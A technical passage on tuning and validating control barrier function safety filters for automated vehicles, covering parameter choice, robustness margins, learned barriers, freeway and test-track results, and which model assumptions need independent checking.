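They also show that a barrier on plain distance can't be used directly, because the car's acceleration doesn't immediately affect how fast the gap changes. If the distance margin is required to shrink at a rate of no more than k times its value, the barrier becomes the time-to-conflict rule, with a required time of 1/k. For example, when k is 0.5 per second, the required time is 2 seconds.

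### How late the car may brake

Any k of zero or more satisfies the theorem for the time-gap barrier, as Gunter and colleagues point out. For the car with a 70-metre gap, the highest permitted acceleration is

(25 − 30)/2 + (k/2)·10 = −2.5 + 5k.

This value is −2 metres per second squared when k is 0.1 per second, zero when k is 0.5, and +2.5 when k is 1.

All three settings keep h positive if the model is exact. If the brakes respond late and the car holds its speed for half a second, the gap and h both shrink by 2.5 metres, whatever the value of k. That loss matters little when h is 10, but with a large k, h soon becomes much smaller. In the table, the leader holds 25 metres per second, and the car uses all its permitted acceleration for two seconds before the delay occurs.

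| k (per second) | Highest permitted acceleration at the start | h after two seconds | h if the car then holds its speed for half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.0 m/s² | 8.2 m | 7.0 m |
| 0.5 | 0 m/s² | 3.7 m | 1.8 m |
| 1 | +2.5 m/s² | 1.4 m | −0.7 m |

A large k also makes the car more sensitive to measurement errors. If the radar overstates the gap by 2 metres, the permitted acceleration rises by 1 metre per second squared when k is 1, but only by 0.1 when k is 0.1.

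A filter that starts braking later must also brake harder. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a car ahead that is travelling at 10. With k at 0.1, the filter starts braking at a gap of 260 metres, and the braking peaks at 1.3 metres per second squared. With k at 0.5, it starts at 100 metres and peaks at 3.7, and with k at 1, it starts at 80 metres and peaks at 5. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car could not brake as hard as the filter requires with k at 1.

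A small k corrects a shortfall only weakly, so it handles a lasting error worse than a large k does, even though the reasoning above makes it look safer. Suppose the car's real acceleration is always higher than commanded by an amount d. In steady following, h then settles at −t·d/k. A 5% downhill slope makes d about 0.5 metres per second squared if the controller doesn't correct for it. The car would then end up 1 metre too close with k at 1, and 10 metres too close with k at 0.1.

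A large k makes the filter more likely to accept a command it should have rejected, especially if the brakes respond late. A small k makes it reject more harmless commands and leaves the car exposed to persistent errors.

### Racing tests with different values of k

*Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (Jardali, Yin and Liu, 2026) tested six fixed values of λ on simulated racing cars. It used the step-by-step condition, in which h may fall by at most a fraction λ in one step. The k that corresponds to a given λ depends on the length of the step. A λ of 0.05 corresponds to a k of about 0.5 per second at ten steps a second, but about 2.6 per second at fifty.

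They also trained a network with reinforcement learning to choose λ at every step. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track, with 25 runs for each track and setting.

| λ | Indianapolis | Kentucky | Laguna Seca | Monza | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 40% | 68% | 60% | 53% |
| 0.30 | 56% | 44% | 64% | 68% | 58% |
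| 0.50 | 44% | 56% | 48% | 84% | 58% |
| 0.70 | 68% | 24% | 56% | 80% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 16% | 12% | 0% | 11% |
| Chosen by the network | 72% | 48% | 76% | 72% | 67% |

Both extremes of λ failed. A smaller λ should keep the cars further apart, but at 0.05 the strict condition probably conflicted with the car's other limits. The controller relaxes its constraints when it can't satisfy them all, and the proof no longer applies once it relaxes the barrier condition.

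The evidence for the network is weaker. It succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, compared with 58 for the best fixed values, a difference that chance could produce. In a smaller test at Laguna Seca, the track used for training, a fixed λ of 0.5 succeeded in 60% of runs and the network in 50%. Jardali and colleagues used a fixed value for their test on a small physical car.

The proof works one step at a time for any λ between 0 and 1, so letting a network choose λ doesn't by itself break it. *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2025) similarly uses a learned policy to adjust k within an interval set by the user. The paper's reason is that a single value is hard to tune without causing deadlocks and won't suit every environment.

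An assessor can check whether the car can always meet the condition at the lowest k in the interval. If so, the car can also meet it at every higher k, because raising k only loosens the limit on acceleration while h is positive. An abrupt change in k can still be unpleasant. In the car-following example, a drop from 1 to 0.1 would change the limit from accelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared to braking at 2.

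Some comparisons show no difference in safety. In *TTCBF* (2026), every tested setting avoided a collision, though an adaptive version drove more smoothly and with less control effort. Such a result supports the tested range but does not show where the range should end.

### A margin for a truck with slow brakes

The condition ḣ ≥ −k·h assumes that the vehicle accelerates exactly as commanded. A robustness margin adds a positive term to the right-hand side, so the filter brakes earlier than the ideal model requires. The theorem permits a margin of any size as long as the vehicle can still meet the stricter condition.

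In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues tested such a margin on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed a leader that braked hard to a stop from 16 metres per second. To make the runs comparable, the researchers fed the truck a recording of the leader's motion. They set k at 0.1 per second.

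In simulation the filter without a margin kept the required distance. On the real truck it consistently failed to, because the truck's actual acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 metres per second squared. The researchers allowed for an error of 4.5 and added the term

g²/(ε₀·e^(qh))

where g measures how strongly acceleration affects h, about 1.6 seconds for the truck at 16 metres per second. A smaller ε₀ gives a larger margin. When q is zero the margin doesn't depend on h, and when q is positive it shrinks as h grows.

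With the margin, the proof guarantees only that h stays above a negative number instead of zero. For q = 0, that number is −ε₀·d²/(4k), where d is the largest acceleration error. The researchers tried nine settings with three runs each, and the table shows six of the settings.

| ε₀ | q | Guaranteed lowest h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
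| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero in every run. The setting in the top row was one of them, but it lowers the permitted acceleration by about 2 metres per second squared at every distance, so the truck followed at about 50 metres instead of the intended 25. With ε₀ at 0.5 and q at 0.4, the reduction is about 3.2 when h is zero but only 0.06 when h is 10 metres, and the truck followed less than 5 metres further back than intended.

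The settings rank differently by guarantee than by measurement. The setting with the best guarantee in the table, −3.8 metres, had the lowest measured h and broke the distance rule on the road. A developer who cited only the guarantee in a safety case would favour that setting, while one who cited only the measurements might choose a setting with a worthless guarantee of −202.5 metres.

Even −3.8 metres is a weak guarantee for this truck. The required distance falls to 2 metres when both vehicles are stationary, so a value of h below −2 would mean they had touched. The theorem therefore does not rule out a low-speed collision at any of the nine settings. The runs are better evidence that the margin helps, but they cover only one braking manoeuvre and one unladen truck.

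A fixed margin must always cover the worst error. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses an adaptive filter that estimates unknown quantities, such as air drag, while the vehicle is moving. The paper proves that this filter always permits every command that the fixed worst-case filter permits, and tests it on simulated adaptive cruise control.

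A developer can also build the margin into the geometry. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) trained a barrier for a mobile robot, treating the robot and pedestrians as a few centimetres larger than they are. In ten trials, pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path, and it avoided them all. In the one trial described in detail, h dipped slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed. The researchers attribute this to tyre slip, delays and noisy perception, which the model left out. The extra centimetres compensated for the error.

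### When a larger margin doesn't help

The truck's margin was based on measurements from the same truck. The right margin size is harder to find for a learned controller because training changes which states and commands occur.

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) studied filters that rely on a model learned from data. They set the margin to cover 95% of the model's errors under the controller that collected the data. Under new controllers trained by reinforcement learning for simulated drones, the same margin covered as little as 3% of the errors.

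The data came from a controller whose commands varied very little beyond its normal reactions. The model couldn't separate the motors' effect from those reactions, and for one of a drone's four motors it learned an effect with the wrong sign. Collecting data with more varied commands raised typical coverage on the drones to between 88% and 96%. Keeping the bad model instead required a margin 5 to 13 times as large, and meeting that margin used up much of the correction the motors could provide.

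They also chose margins by testing candidates on fresh runs of the finished controller. A candidate passed if the test showed, at a 5% error level, that no more than 5% of runs were unsafe. In simulations of a walking robot and a running robot, each with a speed limit, the margins that passed reduced unsafe runs from 80% to 0.1% for the walker and from 28% to 0.1% for the runner. The average reward fell from 2,546 to 318 for the walker and from 2,710 to 1,878 for the runner, largely because the robots moved slowly.

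On another task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could move away from a wall, but the filter checked only one step ahead. With one of the two learning algorithms, no controller passed at any margin up to eight times the original. The same problem arises when a car cannot brake hard enough. A larger margin then requires even more braking, which the car cannot produce, although it may help if it takes effect early enough to keep the car out of that state.

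### Where a learned barrier draws the line

A learned barrier assigns each state a number, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a state counts as safe. Raising the threshold reduces false-safe errors, in which an unsafe state is labeled safe and the car may continue into danger, but increases false-unsafe errors, in which a safe state is labeled unsafe and the car brakes or stops unnecessarily.

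Overall accuracy can hide the difference. The following numbers are from a hypothetical test on 1,000 states, of which 900 are safe and 100 unsafe.

| Threshold on h | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 | 90 | 90.8% |
| 2 m | 8 | 45 | 94.7% |
| 0 m | 20 | 18 | 96.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 4 metres to zero raises accuracy by more than five percentage points but also increases the number of dangerous errors tenfold. Accuracy improves because safe states are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so avoiding needless alarms affects accuracy more than catching danger does.

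The false-safe rate also depends on the denominator. With the threshold at zero, the barrier labels 20% of unsafe states as safe, but only 2.2% of the states it labels safe are unsafe. A developer could truthfully report either figure.

Derajić and colleagues define the false-safe rate as the share of states labelled safe that lead to a violation. They measured this rate and the false-unsafe rate in simulation for 15 systems and three ways of training the barrier. For a rocket landing, a barrier trained without example solutions had a false-unsafe rate of 0.1% but a false-safe rate of 76%. For a robot near a moving obstacle, another training method had a false-safe rate of 0.3% but a false-unsafe rate of 37%. Their own method reduced the robot's rates to 0.2% and 2.4%.

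For the kinematic bicycle, a simple model of a car, their method had a false-safe rate of 1.2% and a false-unsafe rate of 5.0%. A comparison method did better on both, with 0.5% and 3.2%. In these tests the system always took the command that the barrier rated safest, so the rates describe the barrier and give little evidence of how a learned driving controller would behave when paired with it.

Changing the threshold also requires a new proof. If the safe set becomes h ≥ 4 instead of h ≥ 0, the old condition still lets h fall when it equals 4, so the car can leave the new set. The filter has to use h − 4 as its barrier, and a solver has to recheck the conditions for that barrier.

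### Setting the threshold from data

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples instead of by judgement. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to a filter that gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses actions that score above the threshold.

1. Train the filter and then freeze it.
2. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
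3. For a permitted miss rate p, set the threshold at the score in position p·(n + 1), rounded down.

With 999 unsafe actions and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the collected ones, the filter accepts a new one with probability at most 1%. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

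This bound holds for any filter, even a badly trained one, but a bad filter achieves it by rejecting more safe actions. Some of these rejections may result from information missing from the filter's input. For example, if a car's network discards the difference between wet and dry tarmac, a filter that rejects a gap because it is unsafe in the wet must also reject it in the dry, where it is safe.

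Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by grouping similar situations into cells. If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded unsafe action, it has to refuse all actions in any cell that contains one. The share of safe actions that fall in those cells is therefore the smallest share the filter can refuse. In a visual navigation task, they compared three designs with the same bound on missed dangers. A separate network trained only to recognise danger refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

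The same-distribution assumption is a weak point for driving. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) lowers a learned safety value by an amount based only on cases where the network had overestimated safety. It notes that the filter changes which states occur, so the calibration states may not match those in use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the errors observed so far to update the threshold during operation. According to Mootz and colleagues, adaptive conformal inference bounds errors only as a long-run average, so a car could still make several errors close together after entering unfamiliar traffic.

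### What the safety case should record

For each parameter, a safety case should give the value, the range the developer tested, the reason for the choice and how much the result changes when the value changes slightly. Published studies often give only some of these. Gunter and colleagues explain that they chose k = 0.1 based on values in earlier papers and on driver comfort, and add that other values are probably reasonable. That is a fair explanation for an experiment, but driver comfort doesn't show that the value is safe.

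Xu and Alrifaee tested nine values of ψ₀, the scale of their barrier-based training penalty, from 0.04 to 0.20. The total score varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 across these values, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 across the tested settings of the penalties based on distance and time to collision, respectively. The best ψ₀ was 0.20, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

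A map of safe settings is more informative than a single tested point. Molnar and colleagues draw such maps for a cruise controller with two main settings. A sets how strongly the car responds to the gap, and B how strongly it responds to the speed difference. With their values, including a time gap of 1.67 seconds, the proof covers the controller if

|B − 0.6| ≤ 2.4·A/v_max

where v_max is the highest speed of either car. With A at 0.4 and a top speed of 15 metres per second, B must lie within 0.064 of 0.6. At 30 metres per second the tolerance halves to 0.032. In their simulation of an emergency stop, a controller with B at 0.6 kept the time gap, and one with B at 0.3 did not. A setting outside the map isn't necessarily unsafe, but it needs other evidence.

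For the example car, an entry for k might give a value of 0.5 per second and a tested range of 0.1 to 1. It might explain that the developer chose 0.5 because, at that value, approaching a leader 20 metres per second slower requires braking of at most 3.7 metres per second squared, which is still possible on a wet road. It might add that a half-second brake delay leaves h at 1.8 metres in the test case, but would make h negative if k were 1. The entry should also give the values of t, the margin and the step length used in the tests, because each can affect which values of k are acceptable.

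## Road tests of barrier-based controllers

On the road, errors in the radar, the brakes and the vehicle model occur together, and other drivers add disturbances that no model predicts. Gunter and colleagues measured the combined effect in December 2021 and January 2022 by driving their Toyota RAV4 in ordinary traffic around Nashville, Tennessee. They used a barrier that required a time gap of 2 seconds and set k to 0.1 per second.

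### The first freeway study

The RAV4 ran a simple cruise controller that held the speed its driver had set. It did not account for the car ahead, so on its own it would have hit any slower vehicle. A filter capped the controller's commands at the highest acceleration the barrier condition allowed. The car's factory control unit then turned each command into throttle or braking. The controller and the filter each ran 20 times a second, which could delay a command by up to 0.1 seconds. A trained driver sat ready to take over.

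The researchers collected 1.9 hours of data, mostly on freeways, and divided it into 106 car-following sequences. A sequence began when a vehicle came into radar range or cut in, and ended when that vehicle left or another cut in. The car started outside the safe set in 55 sequences, typically because another vehicle had cut in, and inside it in the other 51.

That is about one unsafe start every two minutes. In the proof's model, the gap changes only at the rate w − v, but a cut-in shortens it instantly. No controller can prevent this, so on a busy freeway the guarantee of staying in the safe set holds only until the next cut-in that leaves too small a gap. The theorem's other guarantee, that a shortfall shrinks over time, then matters more. The car returned to a two-second gap in all 55 cases. In some of them the filter did not need to act, because the vehicle cutting in was faster and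 the gap widened on its own. The sample is also small. If one recovery in 20 failed, 55 successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time.

The car also broke the rule when nobody had cut in, which the proof rules out. The smallest time gap was 1.17 seconds and the largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 metres. Both figures cover the sequences that began safely, plus any driving after the car had recovered from a cut-in. Gunter and colleagues attribute the violations to errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, and to disturbances such as changes in road slope.

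The errors need not have been large. With these settings, a downhill slope of about 4.5% alone would produce a shortfall of 8.7 metres if the controller didn't correct for it.

The filter prevented collisions that the cruise controller would have caused, but that controller ignores traffic, so it is easy to improve on. The RAV4's own adaptive cruise control would have been a harder comparison. The filter and the results also relied on measurements from the same radar, so if the radar consistently overstated the gap, the true shortfalls were larger than the recorded ones.

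### Three properties tested separately

In a second study, Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025), in *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, collected 1.17 hours of car-following data in congested freeway traffic. They tested three properties:

- **Forward invariance.** A car that starts in the safe set should stay there. It didn't always, but the largest shortfall was 3.4 metres, and 90% of violations were under 2 metres.
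- **Recovery.** After another vehicle merges too close, the car should move back towards the safe set. It didn't always do so. When the shortfall was more than 5 metres, it was recovering more than 98% of the time.
- **Collision avoidance.** The car never collided, and the smallest gap was 11.7 metres.

The 98% is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that 98 out of 100 cut-ins ended well. Large shortfalls are also the easier test of recovery. With k at 0.1 per second, a car 5 metres short has to regain half a metre each second, but a car 1 metre short has to regain only 0.1 metres. With a two-second time gap, a braking error of 0.05 metres per second squared cancels the smaller gain.

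The drop from 8.7 to 3.4 metres is weak evidence that the filter had improved. The second study had less data, all from congested traffic, and its 3.4-metre figure covers only trajectories that began safely.

The researchers compared the car's commanded and actual acceleration. They suspect that unmodeled errors made the car brake less than the filter specified, much as Alan and colleagues' truck did. Link Lab's *George Gunter*, a profile of the lead researcher, describes a follow-up analysis of road data. The barrier was based on the assumption that the car reaches a commanded acceleration instantly, but a model with a lag fitted the data better.

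Adding the lag to the barrier creates a new difficulty. Let u be the commanded acceleration and suppose the real acceleration a approaches it at the rate (u − a)/θ, where θ is the lag in seconds. The rate of change of h is still w − v − t·a, which no longer contains the command. The command appears only in the rate at which that rate changes:

ḧ = a_L − a − t·(u − a)/θ

where a_L is the leader's acceleration. The filter now needs a_L, which the car has to estimate from noisy speed measurements. A better model of the brakes therefore brings in a new sensing error, and the developer has to find out which of the two errors is smaller.

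### Breaking the rule and nearly crashing

Neither study describes a near-collision. In the first, excluding recoveries from cut-ins, the time gap never fell below 1.17 seconds, so when the car was 8.7 metres short it must have been travelling at least 10.5 metres per second, with a gap of at least 12 metres. A cut-in could leave the car closer. The 11.7-metre gap in the second study is harder to interpret without the speed, because it equals 2.3 seconds at 5 metres per second but 0.4 seconds at 30.

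Still, a shortfall takes away distance the car may need in an emergency. Suppose a car with the first study's settings is 8.7 metres short at 10.5 metres per second, and the leader brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared. Even with perfect brakes, the filter removes the shortfall at only 10% per second. After 2.7 seconds, h is still −6.6 metres and the car hits the leader at about 3.3 metres per second. The filter never commands much more than 4 metres per second squared, leaving about half of the available braking unused. If h had been zero when the leader braked, the same filter would have avoided contact.

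A minimum distance at standstill reduces this risk. *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (Nice, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same time gap and k but adds 15 metres to the required distance. A car that is 8.7 metres short of that distance still has 6.3 metres left when both vehicles have stopped. The team installed the system on two RAV4s and drove them in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24, mainly to test a controller that follows variable speed limits. The barrier set the car's acceleration 59.4% of the time that the system was active, so in heavy traffic its settings affected the ride as much as the controller's did.

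A few hours of road testing is enough to expose a common model error such as unmodeled brake lag, which can cause a violation whenever the car slows down. A single violation without a cut-in shows that at least one of the proof's premises is false.

The same few hours provide very little evidence about crashes. The two studies that measured violations contain about three hours of driving without a collision. If the true rate were one collision an hour, three hours would pass without one about 5% of the time, so the data support only a claim that the rate is below one an hour, or one every 60 miles at 60 miles per hour. A trained driver also supervised the first study, so the absence of crashes is weaker evidence about the filter alone.

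### Lane keeping and drifting on a test track

Two experiments published in 2025 used a barrier-based filter to correct a human driver's steering commands. Both used the same custom-built electric car on closed tracks. Neither tested a learned controller, but a driver who is trying to leave the lane is a fair substitute for an untrusted controller.

In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues gave the driver that task. The car was 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres. The lane existed only in software, so the driver could not see its edges. At 6, 8 and 10 metres per second, the filter turned the wheels back each time and kept the car in the lane. Sideways acceleration stayed below 2 metres per second squared.

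The car left the certified safe set slightly, as the RAV4 had. This did no harm because the set is an ellipse that fits inside the true limits. When the car points straight along the lane, it can move 0.85 metres to either side before it touches a line, but the ellipse allows only 0.60, and the remaining 0.25 metres was enough to cover the error. Vörös and colleagues observed a delay between steering and turning, which their model leaves out, and say that higher speeds would need a model that includes the tyres and the flexibility of the steering.

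In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues tested a barrier while the car was drifting, a controlled slide in which the rear tyres have lost their grip. Their safe set contains combinations of slide angle and turning rate from which the car can still recover. The car used its four motors and rear steering to imitate a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow. As the driver drifted through figures of eight, the filter cut the motor torque and steered against the slide whenever the car approached the boundary of the safe set.

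In one manoeuvre the slide angle stayed within about 41 degrees. When the researchers fed the driver's uncorrected commands into a simulation of the same manoeuvre, the simulated car spun. This comparison probably overstates the filter's benefit, because a driver who felt the car start to spin would have reacted. The filter could also relax the barrier condition when it could not meet it, so the experiment supports the design but does not confirm a strict guarantee.

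### What to do after a cut-in

The standard barrier condition makes h, the actual gap minus the required gap, rise after a cut-in, but the actual gap can shrink to zero while h is rising. Moon, Orosz and Fathy show this in simulation in *Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint*. A car travelling at 30 metres per second must stay 2 metres plus 2 seconds of travel behind its leader, with k set to 0.5 per second. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second cuts in 10 metres ahead, so h starts at −52 metres. The car brakes, which reduces the required gap, and h climbs to about −35 metres within 0.8 seconds, but by then the cars have collided.

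Avoiding that crash would have taken steady braking of 20 metres per second squared, which no real car could achieve, although the simulation set no limit on the brakes. The example still reveals a flaw in the condition, because the cars collided even though the filter satisfied it perfectly.

Their remedy replaces h with a ratio R, the actual gap divided by the required one. R is 1 at the edge of the safe set and 0 at a collision. The new condition requires R to rise at a rate of at least

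k·(1/R − 1)

which grows without limit as the gap closes. In the same scenario the car no longer crashes, but at the first instant the formula calls for braking of about 560 metres per second squared, or 57 times gravity.

A second version stays within the brakes' limits and relaxes the condition when it conflicts with them. The researchers tested it on a more realistic cut-in, with the other car 15 metres ahead and travelling 9.8 metres per second slower. The simulated car avoided a collision whether the leader later sped up or slowed down, although R first fell close to zero. Moon and colleagues left a rigorous proof of the basic version for a later paper. The second version gives no absolute guarantee, because the filter may relax its condition.

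The standard condition does not guarantee recovery by a specific time, because its bound on the shortfall shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) let the designer specify a curve for h that reaches zero at a chosen time, and make the controller follow it. They simulated connected vehicles at a roundabout, where each car has to restore its margin before the next merging point.

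Suppose a car follows a two-second rule, and a vehicle travelling at the same speed cuts in, leaving the gap 20 metres too short. With k at 0.1, the standard filter first brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and its guarantee still allows a shortfall of 7.4 metres after ten seconds. A straight-line recovery curve that reaches zero in ten seconds starts with the same braking but removes the whole shortfall in that time. This method works only if the brakes can follow the curve. The curve controls h, not the gap, so the car still needs a separate condition to prevent a collision.

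### Learned controllers on real roads

Engineers wrote the formulas for all the barriers in the freeway and test-track experiments by hand. Researchers have also run reinforcement-learning controllers on Interstate 24 to smooth stop-and-go traffic. Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, using a control barrier function to supervise a learned controller. This is the closest match to the designs in the training research. A full-size road test of a barrier itself trained by reinforcement learning is harder to find.

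In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained part of a barrier and used it to drive a full-size Lexus. However, they trained the network by imitation, to copy a conventional controller that had access to the true positions of the car and the obstacles. The barriers have a fixed form, and the network uses camera images to set their response parameters, which play the role of k.

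In simulation, the car crashed in 53% of runs without the obstacle barrier and in 28% with it. When the researchers gave the barrier the obstacle's true position, the rate fell to 3%. Most of the remaining crashes were therefore caused by errors in the camera-based position estimates rather than by the barrier. The freeway studies could not have revealed a problem of this size because they used radar and only needed to track the vehicle ahead.

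The Lexus tests were run on a rural test site covered in snow and ice. For safety, most of the obstacles were virtual cars added to the camera image, and only a few runs used a real parked car. The researchers compared individual drives with and without the barrier. In one comparison, the car avoided the obstacle both times but left more room with the barrier. In another, it avoided the obstacle only with the barrier. These drives show that the system can run on a real car, but there are too few of them to estimate a crash rate.

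A project's field tests don't always include its barrier controller. CTS's *Rural Intersection Safety for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, a University of Minnesota project page, reports field experiments at simplified intersections but notes that the barrier controller was not on board.

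## Which model assumptions need independent checking, and how

The freeway violations showed that a premise was false, but linking them to brake lag took further analysis. An assessor can avoid some of that analysis by testing each assumption separately before anyone relies on the proof. The assessor and the developer should agree beforehand on what result would refute each assumption.

| Assumption | Result that would refute it | Who should test it |
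|---|---|---|
| The car brakes as hard and as promptly as the proof requires | One full stop that takes longer than assumed, with the worst permitted tyres, load and road surface | A test laboratory, on a track |
| Sensor errors and delays stay within stated limits | One reading outside the limits | A laboratory with its own reference instruments |
| Other drivers stay within stated limits | A recorded leader that brakes harder than the limit | A road authority or research institute, using recordings the developer has not seen |
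| Each encounter begins in a permitted state | A new leader that appears when h is already negative | The approval authority, from records of cars in service |
| Disturbances follow the stated distribution | Errors that are larger, more frequent or more persistent than predicted | A statistician with access to the raw logs |
| The controller runs at the stated frequency | One interval between commands that is longer than assumed | A software laboratory, with the car's computer under full load |
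| The car runs the software that the proof covers | A different command for the same input | The assessor, after every update |
| The safe set leaves out every real hazard | A crash that begins from a state inside the safe set | Crash investigators |

The developer will already have run many of these tests. Independent repetition matters most where a favourable assumption makes the proof easier, such as strong brakes, a lead vehicle that brakes gently or an accurate radar. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft global regulation, describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external, as part of the manufacturer's safety management system. Such an audit could confirm that the company has a procedure for measuring its brakes, but it would not replace the measurement.

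Simulators need checking too. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. An amendment proposed in June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. That should help an assessor find out whether the simulator used to train a controller included brake lag.

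### A safe state that needs impossible braking

Suppose the example car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stationary vehicle is 60 metres ahead. With a two-second time gap, h = s − 2v = 0, so the car is just inside the safe set. At h = 0 the barrier condition requires that h not fall, whatever the value of k:

0 − 30 − 2a ≥ 0, so a ≤ −15.

No ordinary car can brake at 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times gravity, and heavy vehicles may manage much less. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) cites a minimum braking performance of 5 metres per second squared for buses and the heavier goods vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 covers those vehicles as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

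The theorem is still correct, but it requires a permitted command at every safe state. This state has none, so the proof applies to the car only if the car never reaches that state. A reader who sees only the formula for h could easily miss this assumption.

The car can still avoid a crash if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared without delay. In that case, h falls to about −12 metres and then recovers, and the car stops 3.75 metres short of the obstacle. A delay of an eighth of a second would use up that margin.

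Whether the state can arise depends on how the car meets the obstacle. It does not arise if the filter detects the stationary vehicle early. With k at 0.5 per second, the filter then starts braking at 120 metres, and the braking peaks at 5.5 metres per second squared. Following a moving leader does not lead to this state either. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap, and the leader brakes to a stop at 10 metres per second squared, the braking the filter demands peaks at 7.8 metres per second squared.

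The state can arise when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one, when a bend hides a queue, or when the radar software discards stationary objects as roadside clutter. The sensors must detect the stationary vehicle at least 88 metres away to keep this filter's braking demand within 8 metres per second squared. The braking limit therefore implies an assumption about sensor range. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared of braking, even early detection is not enough, because the demand still peaks at 5.5 if the car holds its speed until the filter acts.

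An assessor can ask a solver to find such states. If b is the hardest braking available, the query is

h ≥ 0 and w − v + t·b < −k·h

which describes safe states where even full braking fails the condition. The developer must then change the barrier or show that those states won't occur. Some queries exclude them with an extra constraint, such as a maximum speed difference of 16 metres per second. That constraint is itself a model assumption and needs evidence.

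For a stationary obstacle, one repair is to use h = s − v²/(2b). Under full braking this h stays constant, so a permitted command exists at every safe state. In the example, h is 3.75 metres when b is 8. The guarantee now depends on b. If worn tyres reduce the real deceleration to 7, the car needs 64 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at almost 8 metres per second. The test laboratory should therefore report the lowest deceleration it measured rather than the average, and measure the delay before the brakes take hold.

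### How hard the car ahead may brake

IEEE Standard 2846, published in April 2022, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers should consider. An overview by its working group, IEEE (2022), defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another vehicle, the only assumption listed is the lead vehicle's maximum deceleration.

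The overview gives that maximum only as a symbol, but it cites two figures from regulations. German rules allow developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. The UN rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand by the system above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The working group presents both as precedents for defining what is foreseeable. However, the UN figure concerns the automated car's own braking, so it is no basis for limiting the assumed braking of the vehicle ahead.

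A later document, IEEE (2024), recommends ways to choose values, update them as a situation develops and validate the choice, but the developer still has to find suitable data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) takes its limits from almost three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The limit for each type of situation is the highest recorded value.

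Setting a limit at the highest value in a sample is risky. Suppose the developer has recorded the hardest braking of each of 1,124 leaders. If the next leader comes from the same traffic, there is a 1 in 1,125 chance that it brakes harder than all of them. At the rate in the first freeway study, a car would meet 1,125 leaders in about 20 hours.

The choice of situation also matters. For vehicles passing alongside, Certad and colleagues found a highest sideways speed of 0.31 metres per second, at which crossing a 3.5-metre lane would take about 11 seconds. They define this situation to include only vehicles whose paths never cross, so a developer can't use the figure as a limit for cut-ins.

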